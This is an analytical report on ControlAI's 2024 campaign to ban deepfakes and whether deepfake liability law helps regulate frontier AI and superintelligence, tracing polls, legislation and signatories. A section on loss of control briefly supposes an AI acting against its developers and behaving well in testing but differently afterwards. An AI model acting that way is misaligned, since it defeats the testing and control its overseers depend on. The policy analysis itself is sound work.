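# Campaigns against deepfakes as a route to regulating catastrophic AI risk

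## The 2024 campaign to ban deepfakes and the case for it as a first step

Campaigners against deepfakes define them as AI-generated voices, images or videos of a person, made without consent, that a reasonable person would take as real. Most deepfake videos online are pornography with a woman's face pasted in. People also clone voices to commit fraud and forge clips of politicians to deceive the public. Between December 2023 and June 2024, ControlAI, a non-profit group, campaigned for governments to ban deepfakes outright and make the companies behind the technology legally liable for them. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, pushed for the same ban with an actors' union and several women's organisations.

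ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and runs, is mainly concerned with superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks) rather than deepfakes. According to ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, the group calls for a prohibition on superintelligence because experts see it as an extinction threat. Extinction is the extreme case of catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or worse. A law against that risk would have to bind the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but face-swapping apps don't need such models. This raises the question of whether a campaign against deepfakes can serve as an on-ramp (a narrower campaign that makes a later, broader regulation easier to win) or whether it uses up effort that the larger cause needs.

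For victims, the harm from deepfakes has little in common with the harm from an AI catastrophe. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), the campaign's policy paper, describes how more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned in October 2023 that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. Each girl was harmed individually, and a court could in principle punish the boys or award her damages. Catastrophic AI risk threatens everyone at once. No such catastrophe has happened yet, and the worst kind might leave no court to hear a claim.

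### From an opinion poll to a parliamentary motion

The campaign's best-known figure comes from a survey of British adults that ControlAI commissioned from YouGov. The survey ran on 18 and 19 October 2023, two months before ControlAI took up deepfakes. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 86% supported a ban on deepfakes and 5% opposed it. In the same survey, 78% wanted a global watchdog for AI, 60% wanted an international treaty against smarter-than-human AI, and 57% wanted to slow the growth of AI capabilities. The deepfake ban was the most popular measure, so ControlAI had evidence that it would be the easiest to win public support for. But the results also weaken the case for campaigning on deepfakes first, since a majority already supported the treaty on smarter-than-human AI.

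ControlAI's *Poll Results* reports that a second YouGov poll, in late November, found support for a ban at 82% in Spain, 77% in France and 74% in Italy. The samples were respectable, at a little over a thousand adults in each country and about two thousand in the UK. But ControlAI describes the question as one about "non-consensual" deepfakes, which few people would defend, and said on its campaign page that only 42% of Americans know what a deepfake is. The polls are good evidence that people dislike deepfakes but weaker evidence that they want a particular law, although 79% of the British sample did agree that tech companies should be liable for harms their technology causes.

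ControlAI's message changed along with its subject. The headlines it collected in October 2023 were about a one in four chance of AI destroying humanity. Every item on its list from January to April 2024 is about deepfakes. In May the items are again about humanity's lack of protection against AI.

ControlAI published a short version of its demands, *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain*, on 31 January 2024, and the full paper by Miotti and his colleague Akash Wasil followed in February. Miotti and Wasil reasoned that a handful of companies build image and voice models, and a few more offer access to them or rent out computing power, but billions of people can make a deepfake and police could not pursue them all. They therefore wanted supply-chain liability, which would extend legal responsibility beyond the maker of a deepfake to those who built the model, offered access to it or supplied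 the computing power. Those companies would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes. Making or spreading a deepfake would be a crime, and victims could sue.

Miotti and Wasil also considered watermarking as an alternative to a ban. In watermarking, a developer hides a signal in AI output so that others can recognise it. They argued that a determined user can remove the signal, and that a pornographic deepfake humiliates the woman in it even when it is labelled. The ban, as defined, did not cover satire or parody.

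ControlAI then took the proposal to politicians. The signatories of its short *Campaign Statement* wanted the law to cover the production of deepfakes as well as their sharing, and to hold to account those who produce the technology or enable its use. By ControlAI's own count in *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 UK legislators signed, from both Houses of Parliament and the devolved assemblies. They ranged from John McDonnell and Richard Burgon on the Labour left to Danny Kruger and Miriam Cates on the Conservative right, with Harriet Harman, Jess Phillips and Caroline Nokes among the better-known names. The statement doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, so we can't infer the signatories' views on either from their support for it.

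ControlAI had two texts ready for legislators willing to do more. One was a draft amendment to a bill already before Parliament, which the group called the fastest route. The other was a complete draft bill, written with the help of parliamentary lawyers, for a backbencher to introduce. The group also had a draft bill for the United States.

The campaign received its most formal endorsement in Scotland. On 27 February 2024 the political magazine Holyrood ran an article paid for by ControlAI, *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy* (Toura, 2024), which reported that 89% of Scottish adults supported a ban. Two days later Kevin Stewart, a Scottish National Party member, lodged a motion in the Scottish Parliament. *ControlAI Campaign* (Stewart, 2024) asked the UK government to consider making deepfakes a crime and holding model developers and service providers liable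 for negligence. Eighteen other members signed it. Signing such a motion expresses a member's opinion and does not commit the parliament to anything.

In April the UK government announced a new offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes of adults. ControlAI added the announcement to its list of campaign coverage. This shows that the campaign was well timed, but not whether it influenced ministers.

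### Where the 400% and the 3,000% come from

Campaign texts repeat the claim that deepfake sexual content rose by over 400% and deepfake fraud by 3,000% between 2022 and 2023. Both figures come from identity-protection companies.

Miotti and Wasil took the first from a report by Home Security Heroes, a website about protection from online identity fraud. According to Euronews (2023), its analysts studied 95,820 deepfake videos, 85 online channels and more than 100 websites. They concluded that 98% of deepfake videos were pornographic and that 99% of the people targeted in them were women. In *Online safety in NI*, a 2026 check of claims made in the Northern Ireland Assembly, FactCheckNI found both percentages supported and close to the results of a separate 2019 count, but cautioned that security firms, not academics, had done the counting. It did not check the 400% figure.

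Another count shows much slower growth. An independent researcher told WIRED in October 2023 that users had uploaded 113,000 videos to the 35 largest deepfake pornography sites in the first nine months of that year, compared with 73,000 in all of 2022 (the AI Incident Database reproduces the article). At that pace, the 2023 total would be about double that of 2022, whereas a 400% rise would make it five times as large, so the campaign may have overstated the growth. It may also have understated the number of videos, because the researcher's nine-month figure is larger than the total that Home Security Heroes counted.

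The fraud figure is less reliable. Onfido (2023), a company that verifies identities online, reported a 31-fold rise in deepfakes in the checks it ran for its clients, and announced this together with a new anti-fraud laboratory. The announcement omits the number of cases. TNW's *Deepfake fraud attempts are up 3000% in 2023* (2023) shows that Onfido was counting attempts, many of them crude face swaps made with free apps. A campaigner who writes that "deepfake fraud" rose by 3,000% is therefore generalising from one firm's count of attempts to all fraud. Sumsub, a competitor, found a tenfold rise over the same two years, according to ASIS International's *Cryptocurrency Industry is Targeted Most in Deepfake Frauds*. These counts all show a steep rise, but none justifies an exact percentage.

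### Three overlapping efforts

ControlAI's campaign is easy to confuse with two others that ran beside it in much the same words.

The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes was a public coalition with its own website. Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* has the institute launching it in February 2024 and lists ControlAI among the supporters. ControlAI, for its part, claims to have "spearheaded" the coalition and says that its members, mostly from outside the field of AI risk, backed ControlAI's policies. The two accounts can both be true. The institute repeats ControlAI's definition and growth figures almost word for word, which would fit an arrangement in which ControlAI wrote much of the policy and the institute ran the coalition. The partners included:

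- SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, and the Artists Rights Alliance, which represents musicians
- the National Organization for Women, Equality Now and the Women's Media Center
- Plan International, a children's charity
- Encode Justice, a student movement on AI
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley

This coalition continued after ControlAI's part in it ended. The singer Annie Lennox joined in August (Cumming, 2024, *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign*), two months after ControlAI closed its own campaign.

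The third effort was *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), an open letter dated 21 February that shares its title with ControlAI's January summary. Its lead author was Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. His website for the letter, OpenLetter.net, belonged to a company funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute only helped to spread the letter by email, according to PR Newswire's *More than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter* (2024). (That press release also stretches the 400% rise over the four years from 2019, an example of how loosely the figure was repeated.) The letter asked governments to criminalise all deepfake child pornography, to punish anyone who knowingly creates or spreads harmful deepfakes, and to hold developers liable if users can too easily get round their safeguards.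 More than 850 people had signed within two days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024), and the total later reached 1,655.

The list of signatories is unusual because it includes people from both AI safety and AI ethics, two groups that often regard each other as a distraction. People in AI safety work mainly on preventing catastrophe from advanced systems, while people in AI ethics work mainly on harms that existing systems already cause. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent scientists to warn of catastrophic risk, signed, as did Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League and a leading figure in AI ethics. Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and, as Insurance Journal noted, two former presidents of Estonia.

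A note under the letter says that signers may have different reasons for supporting it. Buolamwini cited people's rights over their own faces and voices, and the heavier burden that abuse places on already marginalised people. The letter itself, however, opens by noting that many experts fear "significant harm to humanity" from AI.

### The argument for deepfakes as a first step

In nearly everything it published for the campaign, ControlAI argued for banning deepfakes because of the damage they do. Critics later said the group had another motive, to slow AI down in general. Two passages in the campaign's own texts openly connect deepfakes with wider AI regulation. Miotti and Wasil close their paper by calling deepfakes one of the first clear cases in which better AI produces a threat to society, and they urge policymakers to use the chance to build "guardrails and processes that can protect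 society from ever-evolving threats from AI". They cite two of their earlier papers, one on extinction risk and one on a global cap on computing power for AI. On its poll page, ControlAI starts instead with the most advanced AI, arguing that government regulation of it would greatly reduce existential risk and also make deepfakes harder to produce.

Connor Leahy, an ally who heads the AI safety company Conjecture and has appeared with Miotti on ControlAI's podcast, was blunter. He went to the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2024 to speak about deepfakes, and TIME headlined its interview with him *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, a fair summary of what he said. Leahy argued that nearly everyone agrees deepfakes are bad, so a politician risks little by acting on them. He said that punishing users would not be enough, and that the law must reach those who build,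 distribute and host the systems. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, posed a similar problem, and that a society unable to hold developers responsible for fake pornography had little hope of holding them responsible for AGI. He also wanted a moratorium on the largest AI training runs, and called both proposals first steps.

Leahy was speaking for himself, not for ControlAI, but his version of the argument is the most useful to examine because he explained the mechanism. He also told TIME that he worried about laws with symbolic value and no effect, which gives a standard for judging his argument. By that standard, a deepfake law that punishes only users would not help control frontier AI.

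The case for a deepfake ban as a first step rests on two claims that later events can test. One is that legal rules for deepfakes can carry over to frontier AI. Toura wrote that governments could stop deepfakes by regulating "a small number of well-funded AI companies and cloud providers", and Miotti and Wasil named OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the firms in the deepfake supply chain. These firms are also central to frontier AI. If the claim is right, deepfake laws passed since 2024 should place duties on developers and computing providers, and the drafters of frontier AI laws should have borrowed from those laws.

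The other claim is that allies and legislators move on to the larger cause. Bengio and Russell are not evidence for this, because both endorsed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in advanced AI development in 2023, before the deepfake campaign began. A better test is whether the 64 legislators, the actors' union and the women's organisations move on to it. Even a legislator who signed the deepfake statement in 2024 and later spoke out about superintelligence might have done so without the first campaign, so legislators who signed should be compared with colleagues who never did.

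## Whether deepfake law creates rules that frontier AI law can use

The campaign's most detailed rules are in the paper by Miotti and Wasil, which proposes a separate duty for each of four parties in the supply chain: the deepfake's maker, the model developer, the model provider and the computing provider. Whether frontier AI law can use these rules depends on how well the duties suit frontier AI and how many of them legislators have adopted.

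### A duty for each link

The criminal penalties for makers would extend existing law on child sexual abuse material, which already makes it a crime to create such images without AI. Companies would be liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable steps.

Reasonable steps for a developer would include weakening the model's ability to produce sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, training it to refuse requests for them, and showing that users can't easily get round these safeguards. The precedent is a rule that manufacturers must make satellite navigation chips stop working above certain speeds, so that nobody can use them in weapons. Developers would also have to keep illegal images out of their training data. Researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public image collection used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. The organisation behind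 LAION-5B withdrew it voluntarily, and Miotti and Wasil wanted the law to require such care.

A model provider would have to verify its customers' accounts, watch for people trying to make deepfakes and cut off their access. The precedent is banking's "know your customer" rules, which aim to prevent money laundering by requiring banks to check who their customers are, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones.

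Miotti and Wasil put the same duty on companies that rent out computing power. Their example is Civitai, an image-model company that lost its computing supply after outside researchers found child sexual material in its dataset. They name Amazon as the supplier and point out that no law obliged it to act. But the article they cite is about another company, OctoML, ending its partnership with Civitai, so the supply chain may include more companies than their diagram shows.

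In an ordinary negligence case, the person suing has to prove that the company was careless. Miotti and Wasil write instead that companies "must show" they have applied preventive techniques, which would shift much of the burden of proof onto the companies. Their proposal doesn't specify how effective a technique has to be.

Miotti and Wasil discuss a case from January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden told them to save their vote for November. They expected that the caller might face charges under election fraud law, while the companies whose services he used would not have to change anything. Under their proposal, the caller would clearly be a criminal, and a court could also penalise the AI company if it had failed to verify customers or monitor misuse. The company was ElevenLabs, according to a poll quoted by Cumming (2024) in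 *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes*, which found 66% in favour of holding it liable and 14% against. ElevenLabs both develops and offers its voice model, so it would have had duties in both roles.

Existing law covered more than Miotti and Wasil expected. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. The phone company that carried them paid $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully, which is the duty Miotti and Wasil wanted for AI companies. But these were telephone rules, and they did not apply to the company that supplied the voice. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted the consultant of the criminal charges.

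### Where the duties fit frontier AI and where they don't

Several of these duties would be useful against the misuse of frontier AI. To stop a chatbot from helping someone build a biological weapon, a developer needs safeguards that hold up when users try to break them, just as an image company does. It also needs to be able to cut off a dangerous customer.

The duty on computing providers arguably suits frontier AI better than deepfakes. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of computing power, which only a few companies can supply. A deepfake maker can use a home computer, as Miotti and Wasil acknowledge, and never deal with a cloud company. The deepfake campaign also borrowed the idea from frontier AI policy, which is the reverse of what the argument for a first step predicts. One of the sources Miotti and Wasil cite for customer checks by computing providers is a 2023 paper by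 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the oversight of frontier AI.

Deepfake law is a much worse model for rules on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't stop it. A deepfake law targets a harmful output that everyone can recognise, so a developer can test a model by asking it for a fake nude of a real person. Nobody has an equally simple test for loss of control, because a model might behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Customer checks don't help either if no customer is malicious, and the danger could arise inside the developer's laboratory before anyone outside has used the model.

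Rules against loss of control therefore have to apply before a company deploys a model, and sometimes during training. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a modest rule of this kind. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 computing operations, which can be before the training ends. Miotti and Wasil proposed a much stronger rule in 2023, a global cap on the computing power used for advanced AI. Their deepfake proposal includes nothing like a cap, so a company could train a model of any size as long as it kept illegal images out of the data and took reasonable steps against deepfakes.

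Negligence law is also weak here because it deters companies by making them pay for harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Of the precedents in the paper, the speed limit on navigation chips is the closest to what frontier AI needs, since the manufacturer has to build it in before selling the chip. But a regulator can state that limit as a number, and no comparable number separates a controllable AI system from an uncontrollable one.

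### Downloadable models and free speech

The proposal would be hardest on models that anyone can download. A company that offers its model through an API, an interface that sends each request to the company's own computers, can monitor use, block customers and fix faults. The makers of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, can do none of this because it runs on the user's machine. In discussing the Biden call, Miotti and Wasil assume that under their policy malicious users could reach deepfake technology only through APIs. For that to be true, governments would have to stop people from publishing capable voice and image models, or at least demand safeguards that users can't remove. Even then, people would keep the copies they already have, since, as the paper notes, nobody can withdraw software once users have downloaded it.

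Defenders of open models object that publication lets outsiders study a model and small companies build on it, and that a general-purpose tool shouldn't become unlawful because some people abuse it. Miotti and Wasil reply to objections about free speech, watermarking and existing law, but not to these. That is a serious gap, because the same dispute arises in frontier AI policy. If legislators accepted that publishing an image model the developer can't recall is negligent, they would have a strong precedent for treating the most dangerous frontier models the same way.

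Miotti and Wasil reply more fully on free speech. They argue that American law already restricts some speech through copyright and defamation, and that the courts have reconciled those restrictions with the First Amendment. Copyright law allows fair use for purposes such as education and journalism. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court let public officials sue for defamation only over statements made with knowledge that they were false or with reckless disregard for the truth. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), it protected parody. A deepfake law could have similar exceptions, and Miotti and Wasil point to the NO AI FRAUD Act, a bill in Congress under which courts would weigh the public interest in a work against the rights of the person imitated.

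The reply works reasonably well when applied to people who make deepfakes, since the proposed ban already exempted parody. But the speaker won in both of those Supreme Court cases, so they are better evidence of how much a deepfake law would have to exempt than of how much it could ban. Both cases also concern publishers, and offer little guidance on whether a court could punish a company for building a tool that someone else used to speak.

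### What legislators adopted

The Future of Life Institute's *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024) reviews bills in the US Congress, which mostly did not cover developers. The NO AI FRAUD Act would have made cloning services liable only if their primary purpose was to imitate particular people, so a general-purpose image model would not be covered. The institute wanted to cover any service that could make such imitations "without extraordinary effort". Under the bill, a service might also owe $50,000 for a single violation however many deepfakes it had produced, and the institute proposed charging that amount for each person injured. For a separate bill on intimate deepfakes, it drafted a right to sue developers who had negligently failed to take reasonable measures, which is close to what Miotti and Wasil proposed.

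Congress took a narrower course with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act places no duties on developers or computing providers, and the platforms it covers are not among Miotti and Wasil's four links.

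The NO FAKES Act would protect everyone's voice and likeness from unauthorised copies. Senators introduced a revised version on 20 May 2026. According to Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026), the bill would make individuals and companies liable for distributing unauthorised copies, and platforms liable if they knowingly host them. The revision added a procedure for restoring wrongly removed material, an exemption for libraries and research institutions, and some changes for music streaming. None of these changes extends liability to developers. The 2025 version did cover products, but only those designed mainly to copy particular people without permission, a limit the Future of Life Institute had objected to in the NO AI FRAUD Act. In 2024, some House members, including Republican Jake LaTurner and Democrat Joseph Morelle, had called for developer liability,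 as Cumming reported.

Britain also started with distribution. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes and required social media companies to deal with illegal content, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult or ask someone else to, and that offence has been in force since February 2026. In January 2026 ministers said they would also make it an offence to supply tools designed for "nudification" (using AI to undress a person in a photograph). That would cover some developers and providers, but a developer could deny that a tool was designed for this purpose. Miotti and Wasil had seen the same weakness in an earlier British bill, which covered equipment made with the intention of producing intimate images.

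The EU came closest to the campaign's demand. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended to generate such material, and also any system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The provider of a general-purpose image generator can therefore breach the ban without intending any harm. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

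This is very similar to the negligence test in the 2024 paper, which also addresses users who get around safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists measures such as cleaning training data, training models to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, these measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the chance of misuse. But the ban does not cover deepfakes made for fraud or political deception, and it places no duty on companies that only rent out computing power.

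The EU was also more lenient on downloadable models than Miotti and Wasil would have been. Its test asks whether a user can produce the images "without requiring significant technical modification", and the preamble says that any corrections a provider must make later should be reasonable given how it released the system, including as open source. A developer may therefore publish a model if removing its safeguards takes significant technical work. That may be a sensible compromise for nudification, where making abuse harder prevents much of it. But it would be a poor rule for a model that could help cause mass deaths, because one skilled person who removed the safeguards would be enough.

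The preamble also states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate such images. The ban applies once a company puts a system on the market or into service. Even the strictest of these deepfake laws therefore does not restrict development, the stage that matters most for loss of control.

It is also doubtful that the campaign caused the ban. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* attributes it to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had produced sexualised images of real people. The European Commission was reluctant at first. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, thought existing laws were sufficient to a degree, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. The EU had written its rules for the most powerful general-purpose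 models into the AI Act two years before it added the ban, so those rules can't have been based on the ban.

Regulators and courts will now have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard and how hard it must be for a user to defeat, and their answers could still guide similar decisions about frontier models later. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

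### Whether narrow laws replace broad ones

A deepfake law could also do harm if politicians offered it as a substitute for stronger regulation. The EU's ban may be an example, because it came in a package that postponed other parts of the AI Act. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Parliament and Council moved the dates to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They also gave companies with generative AI already on the market four more months to start marking its output as artificial.

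But the order of events doesn't suggest a trade. The Commission proposed the postponements in November 2025, before the Grok scandal, and the regulation's stated reason is that technical standards and national regulators were late. The ban was added afterwards. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the package through the European Parliament, called it a key part of the Parliament's mandate, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The ban may have made the package easier to vote for. The final vote was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), but we can't tell from the total how many members supported the package because of the ban.

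The package also left the rules on frontier models intact. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, finds that legislators rolled back nothing already in force, and the duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, while these changes were under way. The EU therefore has a narrow law on deepfakes alongside its broad law on AI.

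The American evidence is more worrying for supporters of a deepfake campaign. The states have gone further than Congress on frontier AI. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But in an executive order of December 2025, Trump told officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws. The order's list of exemptions covers child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, and leaves room for other topics, but does not include frontier safety.

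In negotiations in June 2026, the White House offered a package that would block state AI regulation for three years in return for Congress passing the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal age-verification law (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Free speech groups objected. Depending on the wording of the block, the NO FAKES Act, a deepfake bill backed by actors' unions, could have helped to remove the only American laws written specifically for frontier safety. This became possible because the bill was popular enough to trade, whether or not anyone campaigning against deepfakes in 2024 intended it.

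A House draft published the same week by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also proposed a three-year override, but offered different terms in exchange. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft included twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The override applies to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That wording would probably spare many deepfake laws, which punish what people do with AI, and affect frontier safety laws most, because they regulate how companies build it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

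Congress worked on frontier AI despite the interest in deepfakes. In July the House had a separate bill on frontier oversight before it, the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes as potentially the first comprehensive national framework. By September Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is the basis of any negligence claim, so the Senate draft shares an idea with the deepfake proposal of 2024. But courts have applied that idea to manufacturers for about a century, and senators could have found it without deepfake law. The deepfake laws that Congress has passed contain nothing like the power to block a model before release.

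## Whether the allies and legislators moved on to frontier AI

ControlAI published the names of the politicians who supported its deepfake statement in 2024. It turned to superintelligence later that year, wrote a second statement for politicians to sign, and published its signatories' names too. Comparing the two lists shows how many politicians who supported the first statement went on to support the second.

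Signatories of the second statement endorse more than a ban on deepfakes. They cite the warning from Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company heads about human extinction, describe superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and ask the UK government to introduce the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful AI systems.

### Who signed both statements

ControlAI's deepfake page lists 63 supporters, one fewer than the 64 the group claims. A May 2026 copy of its superintelligence page lists 120. Twenty-two names appear on both pages, or 35% of the deepfake signatories.

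| | Signed the deepfake statement | Also signed the superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|
| MPs | 41 | 10 |
| Members of the House of Lords | 11 | 7 |
| Members of devolved legislatures | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 22 |

The overlap is far larger than chance would produce. Fifteen of the 41 MPs left the Commons at the general election of July 2024, before the second campaign began. Of the 26 who stayed, ten (38%) also signed the superintelligence statement, compared with about 5% of all other MPs (34 people). The pattern is similar in the Lords, which had no election. Seven of the 11 peers signed again, compared with roughly one in twenty of the rest.

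But the deepfake signatories had already shown some interest in AI and a willingness to lend their names to a campaign group, so they were not a random sample. Lord Clement-Jones had chaired a Lords committee on AI in 2017 and 2018, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, had worked for years on nuclear risk. ControlAI would probably have approached both of them about superintelligence if it had never campaigned on deepfakes. A fairer comparison would be with legislators who had signed another group's statement about AI.

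The count may also miss people who would have signed. ControlAI may never have asked some of them again. Two, Jess Phillips and Stephen Timms, became ministers, and ministers don't normally sign appeals to their own government.

Even if the deepfake campaign had won over all 22, it would account for less than a fifth of the superintelligence supporters. The other 98 had not signed the deepfake statement, and some of them only entered Parliament in July 2024.

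### Asking about extinction directly

ControlAI recruited supporters for its superintelligence campaign through its Direct Institutional Plan, a strategy of briefing lawmakers openly about extinction risk and asking them to take a public position. Its staff emailed parliamentarians they did not know, offered a briefing of about 45 minutes, and then asked for a signature.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that by May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met while leading ControlAI's briefings had signed a statement with the word "extinction" in it. Several MPs and staffers had predicted that nobody would sign, according to her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The argument for starting with deepfakes also assumes that politicians aren't ready to hear about extinction.

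In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author give later figures. By 5 May 2026, they write, ControlAI had 125 signatories after 16 months, with about three full-time staff working on Parliament. It had persuaded 48.5% of the lawmakers it met who did not already support the cause. The climate campaign Zero Hour took five and a half years to sign up 246 parliamentarians, about half as many a year. The two writers disclose their ties to ControlAI. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

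The speed is still impressive, although the 16 months start in December 2024 and García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. The success rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting, so it can't be compared directly with the 35% of deepfake signatories who signed again. The request was also fairly easy for a Labour MP to accept, since it was for a Labour government to keep a promise.

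Both accounts stress that ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. This is hard to reconcile with the list of deepfake signatories it had finished compiling only months before, though perhaps signatures collected by email had not led to working relationships. García Martínez recalls that the first supporters were the hardest to find and that recruitment became easier after 40 or 50. If the deepfake signatories had been ready to move on to frontier AI, ControlAI should have had twenty supporters almost at once. The slow start it describes therefore suggests that the deepfake campaign did little to help the next one.

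García Martínez writes that deepfakes were marginal in 2023 but became an active political issue once AI tools could produce sexualised images on a large scale. She says this led some parliamentarians to question existing law and look more deeply into AI. But she attributes their interest to the spread of the abuse, which would have alarmed legislators even without a campaign.

### Signatures and priorities

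Sceptics reply that signing takes little commitment from a politician and that few signatories treat AI takeover as a priority. One critic looked up what five of the MPs who had signed a statement about extinction had said about AI, and found a single speech on superintelligence, by Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, Grok's sexualised images and the climate effects of data centres, which had worried them before they signed.

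The evidence from debates in the Lords is mixed. Baroness Foster, who signed both statements, used part of a January 2026 debate on AI risks to discuss what chatbots do to children, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a copy of the official record. Lord Fairfax, who also signed both, warned in that debate that there might be only five years left to act. Lord Hunt, who had not signed the deepfake statement, opened a debate later that month on an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its help (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

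The best evidence for the first-step argument is Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed both statements and then, in March 2026, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, including John McDonnell, who also signed both statements. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

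On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. It would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill treats a system as superintelligence if it could seriously damage national security because of its ability to disable or get round the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services.

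A May draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ from the version Sobel presented, would allow life imprisonment for individuals and fines for companies of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. It would also make it a crime to work deliberately on automating AI research, because that could speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid improving certain dangerous skills, such as hacking and manipulating people. Designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers were, how much they used and, where known, for what purpose.

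The data filtering and customer records resemble duties that ControlAI proposed for the deepfake supply chain, although the customer checks originally came from frontier AI policy. The ban on automating AI research has no equivalent in the deepfake proposal.

The bill is very unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law but provides no government time to pass it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such private members' bills very rarely succeed. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government opposed the bill, whose second reading was due on 13 November. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was open to narrower measures on national security.

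More than 70 MPs and peers nevertheless asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, among them McDonnell, Foster and 15 former ministers. Their request is better evidence of commitment than the earlier statement, because they were asking their government to change its position. But the campaign had far more support among backbenchers than access to ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with industry about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

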